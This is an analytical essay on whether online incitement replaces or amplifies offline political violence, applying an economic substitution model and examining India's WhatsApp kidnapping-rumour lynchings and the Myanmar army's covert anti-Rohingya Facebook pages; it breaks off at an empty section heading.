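# Online Incitement and Offline Political Violence: Substitutes or Complements?

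## What it means for online incitement to replace violence or feed it

Online incitement consists of messages sent by internet or phone that encourage or justify harm to a group or to political opponents. Political violence consists of physical attacks with a political or group motive, whether by crowds, individuals, parties or the state. Incitement has become far easier over the past few decades. Someone who wanted to turn a town against its minority once needed a printing press, a pulpit or a radio station, and now needs only a phone. Whether easier incitement leads to more political violence or less remains in dispute.

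Much of the public debate assumes that online incitement increases offline violence. *Online Hate Speech*, Siegel's review of the research, describes how this fear has led governments around the world to pass laws and press platforms to act, and notes that calls for action have seldom rested on comprehensive evidence. But there is also a case that incitement replaces violence. Someone who can abuse opponents online may feel less need to attack them in person, and a party that can frighten its opponents' voters with a video may not bother to hire thugs. Both effects could occur in the same country, among different people.

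### Incitement, dangerous speech and violence

"Incitement" has a narrower meaning in law. Experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012 adopted a plan of action on incitement to hatred, which appears in the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (OHCHR, 2013). The plan draws on a definition of incitement as statements about a national, racial or religious group that put its members at imminent risk of violence, hostility or discrimination. The experts wanted courts to weigh six factors before treating such a statement as a crime: the context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form, the reach of the speech and the likelihood of harm. Recklessness is not enough to make a statement criminal. Incitement is also an "inchoate" crime, meaning the offence is complete before anybody acts on it, provided there was a reasonable probability that somebody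 would. A conviction for incitement is therefore no evidence that violence followed. The looser sense of online incitement includes many messages that no court would punish, such as a rumour that a frightened person forwards to relatives, because these may also affect what happens offline.

The scholar Susan Benesch coined the term "dangerous speech" after she noticed that political leaders in very different countries sounded alike in the months and years before mass violence. The Dangerous Speech Project, which she founded, applies it to any expression that can make its audience more likely to attack people from another group, or to approve when others do so. The definition is deliberately about risk. According to the project's guide, we generally cannot know that speech caused an attack, since people attack for many reasons and often do not understand their own, so calling speech dangerous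 is an educated guess. Violence here means only bodily harm. The definition includes approval because even in the worst episodes a small number of people, mostly young men, do the killing while a much larger number approve.

The five elements of Benesch's framework are the message, audience, context, speaker and medium. The project has found recurring "hallmarks" in dangerous messages: likening another group to vermin or disease, warning that it is about to attack, presenting it as contaminating the audience's own group, alleging that it assaults women and girls, and branding moderates on one's own side as traitors. A hallmark alone does not make a message dangerous. An audience is easier to move if it is already afraid, poor or used to obeying authority. The context also matters, including past fighting between the groups, competition over land or water, and laws that mark one group as inferior.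 The speaker may be a politician or preacher, but may equally be a trusted friend or someone unidentified. The medium matters most when it is the audience's main source of news. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary for speech to be dangerous.

Cheaper messaging changes how many messages people send and by what medium, but it does not by itself create a susceptible audience or a history of violence. The same fall in cost might therefore have no effect on violence in one district and a substantial effect in another.

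Many researchers count hate speech, which only partly overlaps with dangerous speech. Hate speech has no agreed definition, as Siegel points out, and the narrowest definitions amount to dangerous speech. An insult can hurt its target without moving bystanders to violence, and a false warning of an attack can move a crowd to violence without expressing hatred. A rise in hateful posts is therefore a rough proxy for a rise in incitement.

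Researchers often measure violence with data from ACLED, an organisation that logs political violence and protest in every country. ACLED defines political violence as force by a group that has a political purpose or distinct political effects, including force by mobs and spontaneous vigilante crowds. It classifies violent demonstrations as demonstrations, so a researcher who uses only its "political violence" events will miss some riots. Its definition covers force by groups, whereas some of the European and American evidence concerns attackers who act alone.

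Some monitors blur the line between speech and violence. According to iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015), on a Kenyan project that used Benesch's criteria to sort online comments, people who write or pass on dangerous speech can count as taking part in violence. There may be moral reasons to talk this way, but if posting is already violence, then by definition it cannot replace violence. Using "violence" only for physical attacks leaves open whether posting replaces them.

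### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two things substitutes if lowering the price of one reduces the use of the other, as cheap bus fares reduce driving, and complements if it increases the use of the other, as cheap cars increase petrol sales. They measure this relationship with the cross-price elasticity, which here is the percentage change in violence for each one per cent change in the cost of incitement. That cost includes money, the time and skill needed to produce a message, and the risk that a platform will delete it or that the police will pursue its author. If violence falls when the cost of incitement falls, the elasticity is positive and the two are substitutes, with incitement displacing violence. If violence rises when the cost of incitement falls, the elasticity is negative and the two are complements, with incitement amplifying violence.

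Online incitement and violence very often rise and fall together, but this does not show whether incitement feeds violence or replaces it. Suppose the losing side disputes an election result. Its supporters post threats, and some of them burn shops. Threats and arson would both rise that week even if none of the arsonists had seen the posts. The same pattern could also occur if posting replaced some violence, since there might have been more arson without the posts. To tell what effect the posts have, one needs to know how violence changes when posting becomes easier or harder but the election dispute stays the same.

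Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is how a single actor that can use both speech and force, such as a party, a militia or a ministry, decides how much of each to use. The second is how one person's speech changes what other people do.

### One actor with two means

The single actor resembles a firm that makes its product with two inputs, and the theory of the firm supplies an answer. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, sets out how the demand for one input responds to the price of another and counts the result among the most important in the theory of labour demand. Put speech and force in place of capital and labour, and it reads:

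cross-price elasticity of violence = s(σ − ε)

Here s is the share of the actor's costs that goes to speech. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the actor can replace force with speech and still achieve the same amount. ε measures how strongly the actor's total activity grows as that activity gets cheaper.

The formula combines two opposite effects. Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of MIT teaching notes, separates them by splitting production into two decisions, how to make a given quantity most cheaply and how much to make in total. When speech gets cheaper, a party that wants to frighten a given number of voters will use more posts and fewer beatings. This substitution effect lowers violence. But frightening voters has also become cheaper overall, so the party may decide to frighten more of them, partly through additional beatings. This scale effect raises violence.

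Suppose s = 0.2, ε = 1.5 and the cost of speech falls by 10 per cent. Since speech is a fifth of total costs, the cost of each unit of activity falls by 2 per cent, and activity grows by 1.5 times that, or 3 per cent. If speech is a poor replacement for force (σ = 0.5), the substitution effect reduces violence by 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 per cent, so violence rises by 2 per cent overall. If speech replaces force easily (σ = 2), the substitution effect reduces violence by 4 per cent, so violence falls by 1 per cent overall. These numbers are illustrative.

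The sign of the effect depends only on whether σ is larger than ε, and the cost share s changes only its size. With just two inputs, σ cannot be negative, so for a lone actor any amplification must come entirely through scale. Speech and force can be substitutes even though the model assumes that each makes the other more effective. For example, a threat frightens people more when they remember a beating, and a beating frightens more people when a video of it circulates.

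σ is probably high when a party wants to keep its rivals' supporters at home on polling day, because a credible rumour may work as well as a gang, and close to zero when it wants their land, because someone has to physically take it. ε is probably high for a small group that is short of money, because it would do much more if it could afford to, and low for a government that already silences everyone it wants to silence.

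The simple multiplication is inaccurate for large changes in cost because the share s itself changes. Hamermesh also gives the cost function for constant σ. With the same starting values, it implies that a 90 per cent fall in the cost of speech would raise violence by about 34 per cent if σ = 0.5, compared with 18 per cent under the simple multiplication. If σ = 2, violence would fall by about 40 per cent rather than 9, and speech would grow from a fifth of the actor's costs to about seven tenths. Disagreement about σ therefore matters far more for a collapse in the cost of speech than for a small change.

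Hamermesh assumes that firms minimize costs, that doubling both inputs doubles output, that firms compete, and that the price of the other input stays fixed. Parties and militias do not reliably meet any of these conditions, which limits the analogy. The last assumption is perhaps the most doubtful, since speech can change the price of force. If months of abuse persuade the police to look away when a crowd attacks a minority, the price of violence has fallen too, and the formula leaves that out.

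### Speech that changes what other people do

Many worries about online incitement concern cases where one person posts and another attacks. The formula for a single actor does not apply there, because the attacker put none of their own resources into the post. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 100 political attacks a year, 60 by a party's own men and 40 by people the party does not control. When posting becomes easier, the party, for which σ is high, cuts its own attacks by 1 per cent, or 0.6 attacks, but its additional posts raise everyone else's by 2 per cent, or 0.8. A researcher could correctly call speech and violence substitutes after studying the party, or complements after studying the whole country, where attacks rise by 0.2. The overall effect therefore depends largely on how speech influences other people's conduct, which it could do in several ways that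 amplify violence and several that displace it.

Persuasion is the most familiar way for incitement to feed violence. Readers come to believe that a group is vicious or subhuman, and some act on the belief. A witness at the trial of three Rwandan media figures compared the radio station RTLM's broadcasts before and during the 1994 genocide to petrol spread across the country little by little. The Dangerous Speech Project, which quotes him, notes that this was one listener's unscientific impression. If incitement works by persuasion, attitudes should change along with violence. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studies NetzDG, a German law that from 2018 exposed large platforms to fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful posts promptly. Attacks on refugees fell somewhat in the places most exposed to far-right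 social media, but surveys did not show that active social media users' attitudes to refugees improved relative to those of non-users. That is evidence against persuasion as the main route in this case, though attitudes that took years to form might also take years to fade.

Online messages can help people coordinate violence without changing anyone's mind. People who already want to attack learn where and when to gather and, perhaps more importantly, that others will come. Someone who throws a stone at a hostel runs much less risk in a crowd of fifty than alone. If coordination matters, online incitement should affect violence by groups more than violence by individuals. Jiménez Durán and colleagues hand-coded the number of attackers in 10,080 incidents and found that the law's effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one.

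Online incitement can feed violence by changing what people believe others find acceptable. Someone may have disliked a minority for years and kept quiet because he assumed his neighbours would disapprove. When he sees hundreds of them say it openly, he loses that reason to keep quiet. The Dangerous Speech Project describes a gradual process in which each moderately dangerous message that people accept makes a worse one easier to accept, until the ordinary barriers to violence wear away. Benesch told The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, that anonymity and disinhibition online shift the norms of speech, and that a young person will more readily forward a dangerous message than repeat it to a parent. Norms can shift this way without any change in private opinions, which is one reason a survey of attitudes cannot rule out every way that incitement might feed violence.

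Fear and the urge to retaliate can move people to violence even if they feel no hatred. A speaker can accuse the enemy of planning whatever the speaker's own side means to do, so that attack looks like self-defence. Scholars call this "accusation in a mirror", after a propaganda manual found in Butare, Rwanda, after the genocide, which recommended the tactic. Speakers can also spread fear without intending harm. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) gives the example of a false rumour that a rival group is about to attack. People pass on such warnings in good faith, which may help them spread further than plain abuse. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of fear speech in Indian WhatsApp groups, says that such speech cannot be pinned down as the cause of violence but lowers the threshold for it. Retaliation can also run from violence to speech.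 *Hate in Word and Deed*, which compared Twitter posts with records of London's Metropolitan Police, found that anti-Islamic speech online followed Islamophobic incidents offline and did not precede them.

The simplest argument that online incitement replaces violence is that it lets people vent. In one version, angry people release their anger by posting and have none left to act on offline. In a more political version, people who can state a grievance and get a hearing have less need of force. The Dangerous Speech Project makes the political argument, saying that denying people free speech often leaves them no peaceful means of resolving grievances and so makes violence more attractive. It offers no measurement of this effect, and its argument is about speech in general. Even if silencing people makes them violent, it doesn't follow that making it easier to call for killing makes them peaceful,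 since both could be dangerous.

Time spent online may reduce violence whatever the messages contain, because young men at a screen on a Saturday night are not out on the streets. A televised football match would have the same effect. If so, violence should fall during the hours of use. This complicates any study of outages, including the work on internet failures and attacks on refugees in Germany, because an outage removes hateful posts but also frees people's evenings. Such studies therefore measure only the net effect of the two changes.

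The substitution effect in the formula is a shift of effort toward means that achieve more with the same resources. An organiser with ten volunteers can assign them to phones or to the street, and will move some to phones when phone work becomes more productive. Theories that states and armies come to prefer information to force extend this idea to a larger scale. Unlike venting or time spent at a screen, this shift depends on someone planning it, so we would expect to find it more in organisations with budgets than in crowds.

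### What a study has to separate

Evidence on any of these routes has to keep apart a shared cause, the effect of exposure and the effect of cost.

Online and offline hostility often have shared causes. The abstract of *Hate in the Machine* (2023, on the VOX-Pol site) notes that both kinds of hate peak in tandem after political votes and terror attacks, and the study looks for a link that holds apart from such triggers. *Symptom or Culprit* (2023) examines a less visible shared cause, air pollution. When a refinery has an unexpected production outage, volatile organic compounds nearby rise by 7 per cent, and aggressive behaviour increases both online and offline. The paper uses this variation as a first step towards isolating the effect of online hostility. But polluted air reaches attackers as well as people who post, so comparing places near refineries cannot by itself show whether online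 hostility leads to violence. It would help to study people who read the posts but breathe clean air.

Exposure is the number of people who see a message and how often they see it. Researchers can change it directly, by altering volunteers' feeds, or use an outside change, such as a broken cable. If the people who saw more and the people who saw less lived through the same events, the difference between them is the effect of reading. But even a clean estimate of that effect does not measure how many more messages speakers would send if messages cost less, whether readers with limited time would see them, or whether speakers would give up something else, including violence, to send them. Suppose a 10 per cent fall in cost brings 10 per cent more messages, but readers see only 3 per cent more because their attention is limited. If violence rises by 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in exposure,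 the fall in cost raises violence by only 0.3 per cent, so a real effect of exposure can mean a very small effect of cost.

The German law comes closer to a change in cost. Jiménez Durán and colleagues liken its fines to a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm they do to others. They found that municipalities one standard deviation higher in Facebook followers of the far-right party AfD had a 1 per cent reduction in attacks on refugees after the law. This result fits complements, since hateful speech became more costly and violence fell. But the fines threatened the platforms, not the people who posted, and the law changed what people read as well as the cost of posting. The toxicity of refugee-related tweets by the most toxic quarter of users fell by 19 per cent. The study also did not measure how much the law raised the cost of a hateful post, so the 1 per cent cannot be converted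 into an elasticity.

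## The WhatsApp-linked lynchings in India

In 2017 and 2018, crowds in India killed dozens of strangers they took for child kidnappers. Reporters and police traced most of the attacks to rumours on social media, particularly WhatsApp. Most people who spread the rumours seem to have been frightened rather than hateful. The case also allows a check that the German law did not, because in July 2018 WhatsApp made it harder for users themselves to forward messages.

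### The rumours

Sending video in India became much cheaper shortly before the lynchings. *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a London School of Economics study by Banaji and Bhat, describes how the mobile network Jio entered the market in 2016 and gave away calls and data for almost a year, which forced its rivals to cut their prices. Smartphones and cheap data then reached villages that had never had the internet. In May 2017, mobs in the eastern state of Jharkhand killed seven people in two attacks after kidnapping rumours spread on WhatsApp. The data-journalism site IndiaSpend counted eight attacks in all of 2017 and 61 between January and early July 2018, in figures that the fact-checking site BOOM republished as *Child-Lifting Rumours* (2018).

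One video that reached villages in the western state of Maharashtra showed a row of dead children while a man said in Hindi that outsiders had stolen their organs. It ended with an instruction to viewers to share it in all their groups. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* traced the photograph to a chemical attack in Syria. Another clip appeared to show a man on a motorbike snatching a child. According to the BBC's *Social media rumours in India*, it came from a safety film made in Pakistan, and somebody had cut the ending, in which the rider brings the child back and holds up a warning about kidnapping. The BBC estimates that mobs stirred up by this clip killed ten people.

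### Rainpada, 1 July 2018

Rainpada is a farming hamlet of about a thousand people in Dhule district, Maharashtra. Most residents are Adivasi, or indigenous, and many cannot read. BuzzFeed News found that rumours arrived through village WhatsApp groups, whose members included young people working in the cities, and then spread by word of mouth. A village council member who owned only a basic phone had heard them for months. In a nearby hamlet, parents had stopped going to the fields to avoid leaving their children alone.

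WhatsApp was not the only channel. Police told the news site The Wire that the rumours also spread by SMS. A farmer told the news site Scroll.in that local television had warned of kidnappers and withdrawn it some days later. Frontline's *Lynching of nomads in Maharashtra* reports that two days before the killings, a television channel showed a clip about men in traditional dress trying to abduct an infant near Sakre, about 20 kilometres from Rainpada. The district police had meanwhile spent six weeks sending out messages saying that the kidnapping gangs did not exist.

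On the morning of Sunday 1 July, five men got off a bus near Rainpada on the day of its weekly market. They belonged to the Nath Gosavi, a nomadic community whose members live largely on alms and usually report to the police when they reach a new place. One of them spoke to a young girl and may have offered her biscuits. A student raised the alarm and began to question the men. Others joined in, and a crowd beat the men and chased them about a kilometre to Rainpada. A mason who saw the attack told Scroll.in that he and another man pushed the five into the village council office, locked the door and called the police. He said people in the crowd called in others from nearby villages, who came with sticks and stones, many of them drunk. The crowd broke down the door and beat all five to death while bystanders filmed.

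Accounts of the police response conflict. The mason says officers took nearly two hours to arrive from a station 20 kilometres away. He says that only five or six came, although he had warned them of a mob of hundreds, and that the victims were still alive when they arrived. An officer told The Quint that the call came at about eleven and that all five men were dead when his team arrived at about noon. He put the crowd at 3,000, while other estimates are as low as 200. If the mason is right, a larger police party might have saved the men, regardless of what the attackers had seen on their phones.

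Police used the bystanders' videos to identify suspects and arrested 28 people. The district police chief told BuzzFeed News that 26 of them were aged 20 to 25 and used WhatsApp. This is weak evidence that the app caused the attack, since many young men in the district used it and did not attack anyone. Defence lawyers said their clients had believed the WhatsApp videos. That may well be true, but it is also the most sympathetic defence available.

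At Rainpada, rumours built up fear over weeks, and the crowd then gathered within an hour or two. Phone messages played a much larger part in the final stage of a killing twelve days later at Murki, in the southern state of Karnataka. According to *Child Lifting Rumours*, the spreadsheet of cases behind IndiaSpend's count, a mob killed a software engineer half an hour after a WhatsApp message warned of "child-lifters in red car". Police traced the message to a villager who ran about a dozen WhatsApp groups.

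### How many people died

Published tolls for the kidnapping panics range from 29 to nearly 50, largely because they cover different periods. IndiaSpend searched English-language news back to 2010 and included attacks that killed nobody. The BBC counted only deaths that several news outlets confirmed. BuzzFeed News counted only killings that officials blamed on WhatsApp. Scroll.in later published an updated count from FactChecker, a sister publication of IndiaSpend.

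| Count | Period | What it includes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuzzFeed News | From May 2018 until after late August | Lynchings that officials blamed on WhatsApp | 29 in 16 lynchings |
| BBC | Two years to July 2018 | Fatal attacks over social media rumours | 31 in 23 attacks |
| BOOM | January 2017 to 5 July 2018 | All reported attacks over kidnapping rumours | 33 in 69 attacks |
| Scroll.in | 2012 to August 2019 | All reported attacks over kidnapping rumours | 44 in 87 attacks |

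Even these figures are rough. IndiaSpend's totals for 2017 and 2018 add up to 35 deaths, not 33, and Banaji and Bhat give "over 40" in one place and "nearly 50" in another. The label "WhatsApp lynchings" is also imprecise. IndiaSpend attributed 77 per cent of its 69 cases to false news on social media, but its sources named WhatsApp in only 19.

India's crime records bureau kept no separate figures on lynchings. The home ministry told parliament that mobs had killed 45 people in 40 cases between 2014 and early March 2018, but it did not give motives. For the same period, IndiaSpend's two databases, on kidnapping rumours and cow protection, record 80 cases and 41 deaths, even though they exclude killings over caste and other causes.

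### Why people forwarded the messages

Banaji, Bhat and their team worked in four large states between November 2018 and August 2019. They held 65 in-depth interviews, 16 focus groups and 10 expert interviews, reached about 275 WhatsApp users, and examined more than 1,000 messages that participants volunteered. They found that prejudice explains more of the dangerous forwarding than ignorance does. The typical person who spreads hateful falsehoods about Muslims or Dalits (the groups at the bottom of the caste order) is an upper- or middle-caste Hindu man who is good with technology. Poorer rural users with little technical skill, whom the press tends to blame, are less likely to forward such material.

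Kidnapping rumours, by contrast, spread because people distrusted strangers and trusted whoever had sent the message. Some thought they had a civic duty to warn others, and some enjoyed being the first in the neighbourhood to know. Several participants admitted forwarding messages after reading two lines or watching a few seconds of video. One student blamed fake messages on villagers who could not read, but minutes later described videos of an attack in Kashmir that he had believed and shared, though they were mostly false.

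The study offers stronger evidence about the forwarding of messages than about the killings. No participant admitted to spreading falsehoods deliberately, so the finding about prejudice rests on how people talked and what they sent. The researchers found participants through trusted local contacts, which was probably the only practical way but does not give a representative sample. They also did not compare the sites of lynchings with places where the same messages circulated but no mob formed. They judge that commentators have overestimated the role of technology and underestimated that of television, ministers' speeches and local conditions. But they report that in almost every documented lynching, people used WhatsApp or a similar service to spread claims about the victims, gather the mob and circulate pictures afterwards.

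### Cow-protection killings

Many Hindus regard cows as sacred, and groups of self-appointed cow protectors attack people they accuse of slaughtering or smuggling cattle. The press often counts their victims together with those of the kidnapping panics. Both kinds of violence involve crowds and phones, but they have little else in common. IndiaSpend found that Muslims made up 88 per cent of those killed over cattle. Of the 33 people killed over kidnapping rumours, it identified 14 as Hindu and 3 as Muslim, and reports did not give the religion of the rest.

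Cow protectors have organisations and political allies. Human Rights Watch found that they killed 44 people between 2015 and 2018, often with support from police and Hindu nationalist politicians, Scroll.in reports. In July 2018 a government minister, Jayant Sinha, garlanded eight men convicted of lynching a meat trader. Prosecutions often went badly. In one failed case, police held no identification parade and did not seize the phone that held a video of the attack (Human Rights Watch 2019). In another case, The Wire reports, a court in Rajasthan sentenced four men to seven years and acquitted a local leader of the Vishwa Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist organisation, for lack of evidence.

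A cow-protection group resembles the single actor with two means, because it can choose between threatening Muslims online and beating them, and it can film the beatings. Attack counts show that cheap data did not start the violence. Of the 85 cattle-related attacks IndiaSpend recorded from 2010, 98 per cent came after the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party won national power in May 2014, more than two years before Jio cut the price of data. But 37 of the 85 took place in 2017, when data was already cheap. The counts are not enough to separate the substitution effect from the scale effect.

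The kidnapping panics apparently had no such planner. Nobody has identified who made the videos, and the people who forwarded them were not choosing between a message and a killing, so the substitution effect does not apply. Forwarding could still have reduced violence in other ways, for instance if parents who had shared a warning felt they had done enough, but the reconstructions contain no evidence of this.

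### Did the app add deaths?

Mobs killed people over rumours in India long before smartphones. Global Voices (2018), reporting on the killing of two young men in Assam, says that lynching there is not new and that the rumours that June were about witches as well as child abductors. BuzzFeed News repeats an unsourced figure of more than 2,000 lynchings between 2000 and 2012. If that figure is right, mobs killed about 150 people a year before WhatsApp was common, and the 24 deaths that IndiaSpend counted in the first half of 2018 would be a modest addition to a poorly measured total. WhatsApp might have added deaths, shifted them to other pretexts or places, or only made them more visible.

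Better reporting accounts for some of the rise in recorded attacks. IndiaSpend found only one kidnapping-rumour attack between 2010 and 2016, which is hard to believe given that it also reports that families hesitate to go to the police. English-language papers probably missed many village beatings, and an attack that bystanders film is more likely to become news. But better reporting cannot easily explain the rise from 8 attacks in a year to 61 in six months. It also does not explain why reports of kidnapping-rumour attacks died out in the second half of 2018, when, as Scroll.in points out, cow-protection lynchings were still making headlines.

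It is harder to rule out that the rumours redirected violence that would have happened anyway. Some of the crowds might otherwise have attacked a supposed thief or witch. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues against blaming WhatsApp and sees a broader normalisation of vigilante violence since 2014. If vigilantism in general had become acceptable, kidnapping would have been one pretext among several. Where the mobs formed is some evidence against this. The child-lifter is an old figure of folklore in parts of India, but according to Scroll.in, mobs also formed in western and southern areas where people seemed to have no word for one and used the local word for thief. The messages had evidently spread the fear of child-lifters to places that did not have it before. At Rainpada, the council member insisted that his village had no history of violence.

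Real kidnappings do not explain the pattern either. Recorded abductions of children rose by 41 per cent between 2014 and 2016, but Uttar Pradesh, the state with the most abductions, does not appear in IndiaSpend's list of mob attacks. Jharkhand, which had the most deaths from mob attacks, ranked nineteenth for abductions.

The rumours probably caused additional deaths in 2018, and phones probably helped them spread. It is much less certain how many of those deaths would have occurred if the rumours had spread only by television, SMS and word of mouth. WhatsApp adoption alone predicts little, since the app grew from about 200 million Indian users in 2018 to 400 million in 2019 while the attacks declined and then rose again.

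### Raising the cost of forwarding

On 19 July 2018, with the government threatening to sue, WhatsApp announced a limit on forwarding. Users in India could forward a message to five chats at once and users elsewhere to 20 (Fortune, 2018). In India, WhatsApp also removed a shortcut button for forwarding pictures and video. In January 2019, it extended the five-chat limit worldwide (DW, *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding*, 2019). From April 2020, users could forward a "highly forwarded" message to only one chat at a time (MIT Technology Review, *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation*, 2020).

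These limits make spreading a rumour take more effort. Somebody who wants to reach 20 chats must now forward a message four times instead of once, though somebody who wants to reach three is unaffected. A group could hold 256 people at the time, so a single forward to five groups could still reach more than 1,200. The villager at Murki with his dozen groups would have needed three forwards, perhaps a few more seconds of work. The limit probably discourages casual users who forward on impulse more than organisers with time and volunteers, who can also copy and paste the text. It also had no effect on phones running an old version of the app. BuzzFeed News checked a dozen handsets around Rainpada and found the latest version on only one.

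Evidence of how the limits affected forwarding comes mainly from WhatsApp itself. According to Gadgets 360, the company said that the five-chat limit reduced forwards by 25 per cent worldwide. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) gives the company's figure for the one-chat limit, a 70 per cent fall in highly forwarded messages within about two weeks.

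*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated the effect of forwarding limits. The researchers joined public political groups in India, Brazil and Indonesia, 5,839 of them in India, and linked any two groups that shared a member. They modelled a false message as an infection, in which each person who saw it had some chance of passing it on to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups. Lower limits slowed the spread at least tenfold, but a sufficiently contagious message still reached almost everybody. When the team used the real intervals between posts in the Indian groups, 60 per cent of users had seen the message within 200 minutes, even under the limit of five. The model holds each person's chance of sharing a message constant, whereas an extra step might make some people give up, as WhatsApp's 25 per cent figure suggests.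 A delay of hours would matter little to a rumour like Rainpada's, which had months to circulate. It could matter when a crowd is gathering, but the message then needs to reach only a few groups.

None of these figures measure violence. The attacks declined after July 2018, but WhatsApp's limit was only one of several changes that month. The home ministry ordered the states to act on 5 July, and police arrested scores of people and issued more public warnings. Later in July the Supreme Court issued directives on preventing and punishing lynching, which the courts still invoke. Eight years later, The Quint's *Between Murder and Mob Lynching* describes a judge in Madhya Pradesh who convicted seven men of a 2022 killing and expressly called it mob lynching. The panic may also have subsided on its own. Public warnings did not always work. In June, a mob in the north-eastern state of Tripura had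 killed a man the government had hired to dispel the rumours.

The attacks returned in the summer of 2019, while the five-chat limit was in force. Mobs in Bihar killed five people in August. Scroll.in reported 20 attacks in Rajasthan in three days that month. None of them appear in IndiaSpend's spreadsheet, so the press counts miss many attacks that kill nobody. The spreadsheet lists 44 attacks and ten deaths from 24 July to 19 October 2019, compared with 54 attacks and about 22 deaths from 22 May to 28 July 2018.

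IndiaSpend's staff also recorded what had set off each attack. They attributed 39 of the 54 attacks in the 2018 period to WhatsApp or other social media, but only one of the 44 in the 2019 period, when they attributed 40 simply to suspicion. The limit on forwarding may have reduced the spread of viral rumours without stopping the attacks, or reporters may have stopped asking where the rumours came from. Police in Patna, the capital of Bihar, still blamed social media for most of the attacks there. People may also have known the kidnapping story by 2019 and needed no new message to act on it, in which case the limit would have come too late to undo the effect of earlier messages.

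## Facebook and the attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar

Nobody has identified a planner behind India's kidnapping rumours, but in Myanmar the army spread much of the incitement and did most of the killing. It ran covert Facebook pages against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim and largely stateless minority in the western state of Rakhine, while its soldiers drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. It is much harder to establish whether the incitement made the violence worse.

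### From cheap SIM cards to the 2017 operations

Myanmar came online late and very quickly. Most people could not afford a SIM card until 2014, when the foreign operators Telenor and Ooredoo entered the market and sold them for less than two dollars. According to *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* (2018), an essay from the US think tank New America, Facebook became the main way onto the internet for many people. The government also made official announcements there. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, quoted in *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* (Douek 2018), thought that these announcements encouraged inexperienced users to treat Facebook as a reliable source.

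The army drove more than 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and nearly 250,000 in 1991, with killing, torture and rape on both occasions. In 2012, serious violence broke out between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine after three Muslim men allegedly raped and murdered a Buddhist woman. Hostile posts about the Rohingya became more common on Facebook from then on.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, reconstructs the army's "clearance operations" in detail. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) recounts that the first ran from 9 October 2016 to 1 February 2017 and forced about 87,000 Rohingya to flee. On 25 August 2017, an armed Rohingya group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked police and army posts, and a much larger operation followed. Soldiers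 executed men and adolescent boys, raped women and girls, and burned villages. The operation officially ended on 5 September, but burning and bulldozing continued into 2018 and partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages.

The court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment. Myanmar says it was fighting terrorists. The judges agreed that ARSA had attacked first but found that many features of the operations did not fit a counter-insurgency. They held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide.

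### The army's pages

In August 2018 Facebook removed 43 pages that investigators later tied to the army. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence for future trials, analysed their posts from July to December 2017 in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). Six of the pages were linked to people and organisations that Facebook had banned over human rights violations, and nearly all of these were openly military. The other 37 displayed no connection to the army. Some of them covered celebrity news and popular culture, according to AFP's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

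The investigators found that the pages often shared creators, administrators and editors, and often posted from the same IP addresses as the army. Several pages posted identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other. The investigators counted 10,485 items of hate speech on 36 of the 43 pages, about 57 a day in total, or an average of one to two a day on each of the 36. Some items presented the Rohingya as terrorists who wanted to Islamise the country. Others claimed that their high birth rate threatened Burmese racial purity.

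The commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that as many as 700 people had worked in shifts on a secret army operation that began several years earlier, building up followings for pages with no visible link to the army and then filling them with propaganda. Douek notes that Facebook removed a further batch of entertainment and beauty pages, with about 1.35 million followers, only after the newspaper pointed them out. Benesch's framework suggests a reason for the disguise, since someone who distrusted the army after decades of military rule might still trust a singer's fan page.

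The campaign also worked by spreading fear. CCDCOE's *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, an entry in a catalogue of state cyber operations, records that military intelligence used Facebook to warn both Muslims and Buddhists that the other side was about to attack. These warnings fit the aim the Times described, which was to make people feel vulnerable so that they would look to the army for protection. If the army had wanted only to turn Buddhists against Muslims, it would have had little reason to frighten Muslims.

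### Whether the posts came first

The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts from a Facebook group with 55,000 members who supported Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement. Activity spiked on 24 and 25 August 2017, around the time of ARSA's attack, and interactions with posts tripled. In September, Global Voices' *Myanmar violence sparks online war with anti-Rohingya hate speech* described a wider surge of hate speech and false news after the violence.

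This resembles the pattern in the London police data, where anti-Islamic posts followed incidents offline. The militants' attack set off both the online anger and the army's operation, so the timing alone is no evidence that the anger led to the operation. The US State Department judged that the operations were "well-planned and coordinated", and planning on that scale takes longer than a day or two. ARSA's attack may not explain the whole spike, because on 24 August a commission led by Kofi Annan published its recommendations on Rakhine State, a subject nationalists cared about a great deal.

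Serrato's figures describe how committed nationalists reacted to ARSA's attack, but the army's hate speech began earlier. The IIMM's analysis included the 55 days before the attack, when the army's pages were already spreading it. The army's audience responded more strongly after ARSA attacked. The earlier posts need not have caused the violence against the Rohingya, because an army that plans an attack and wants to prepare the public will post first whether or not the posts help.

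### What the army could have gained

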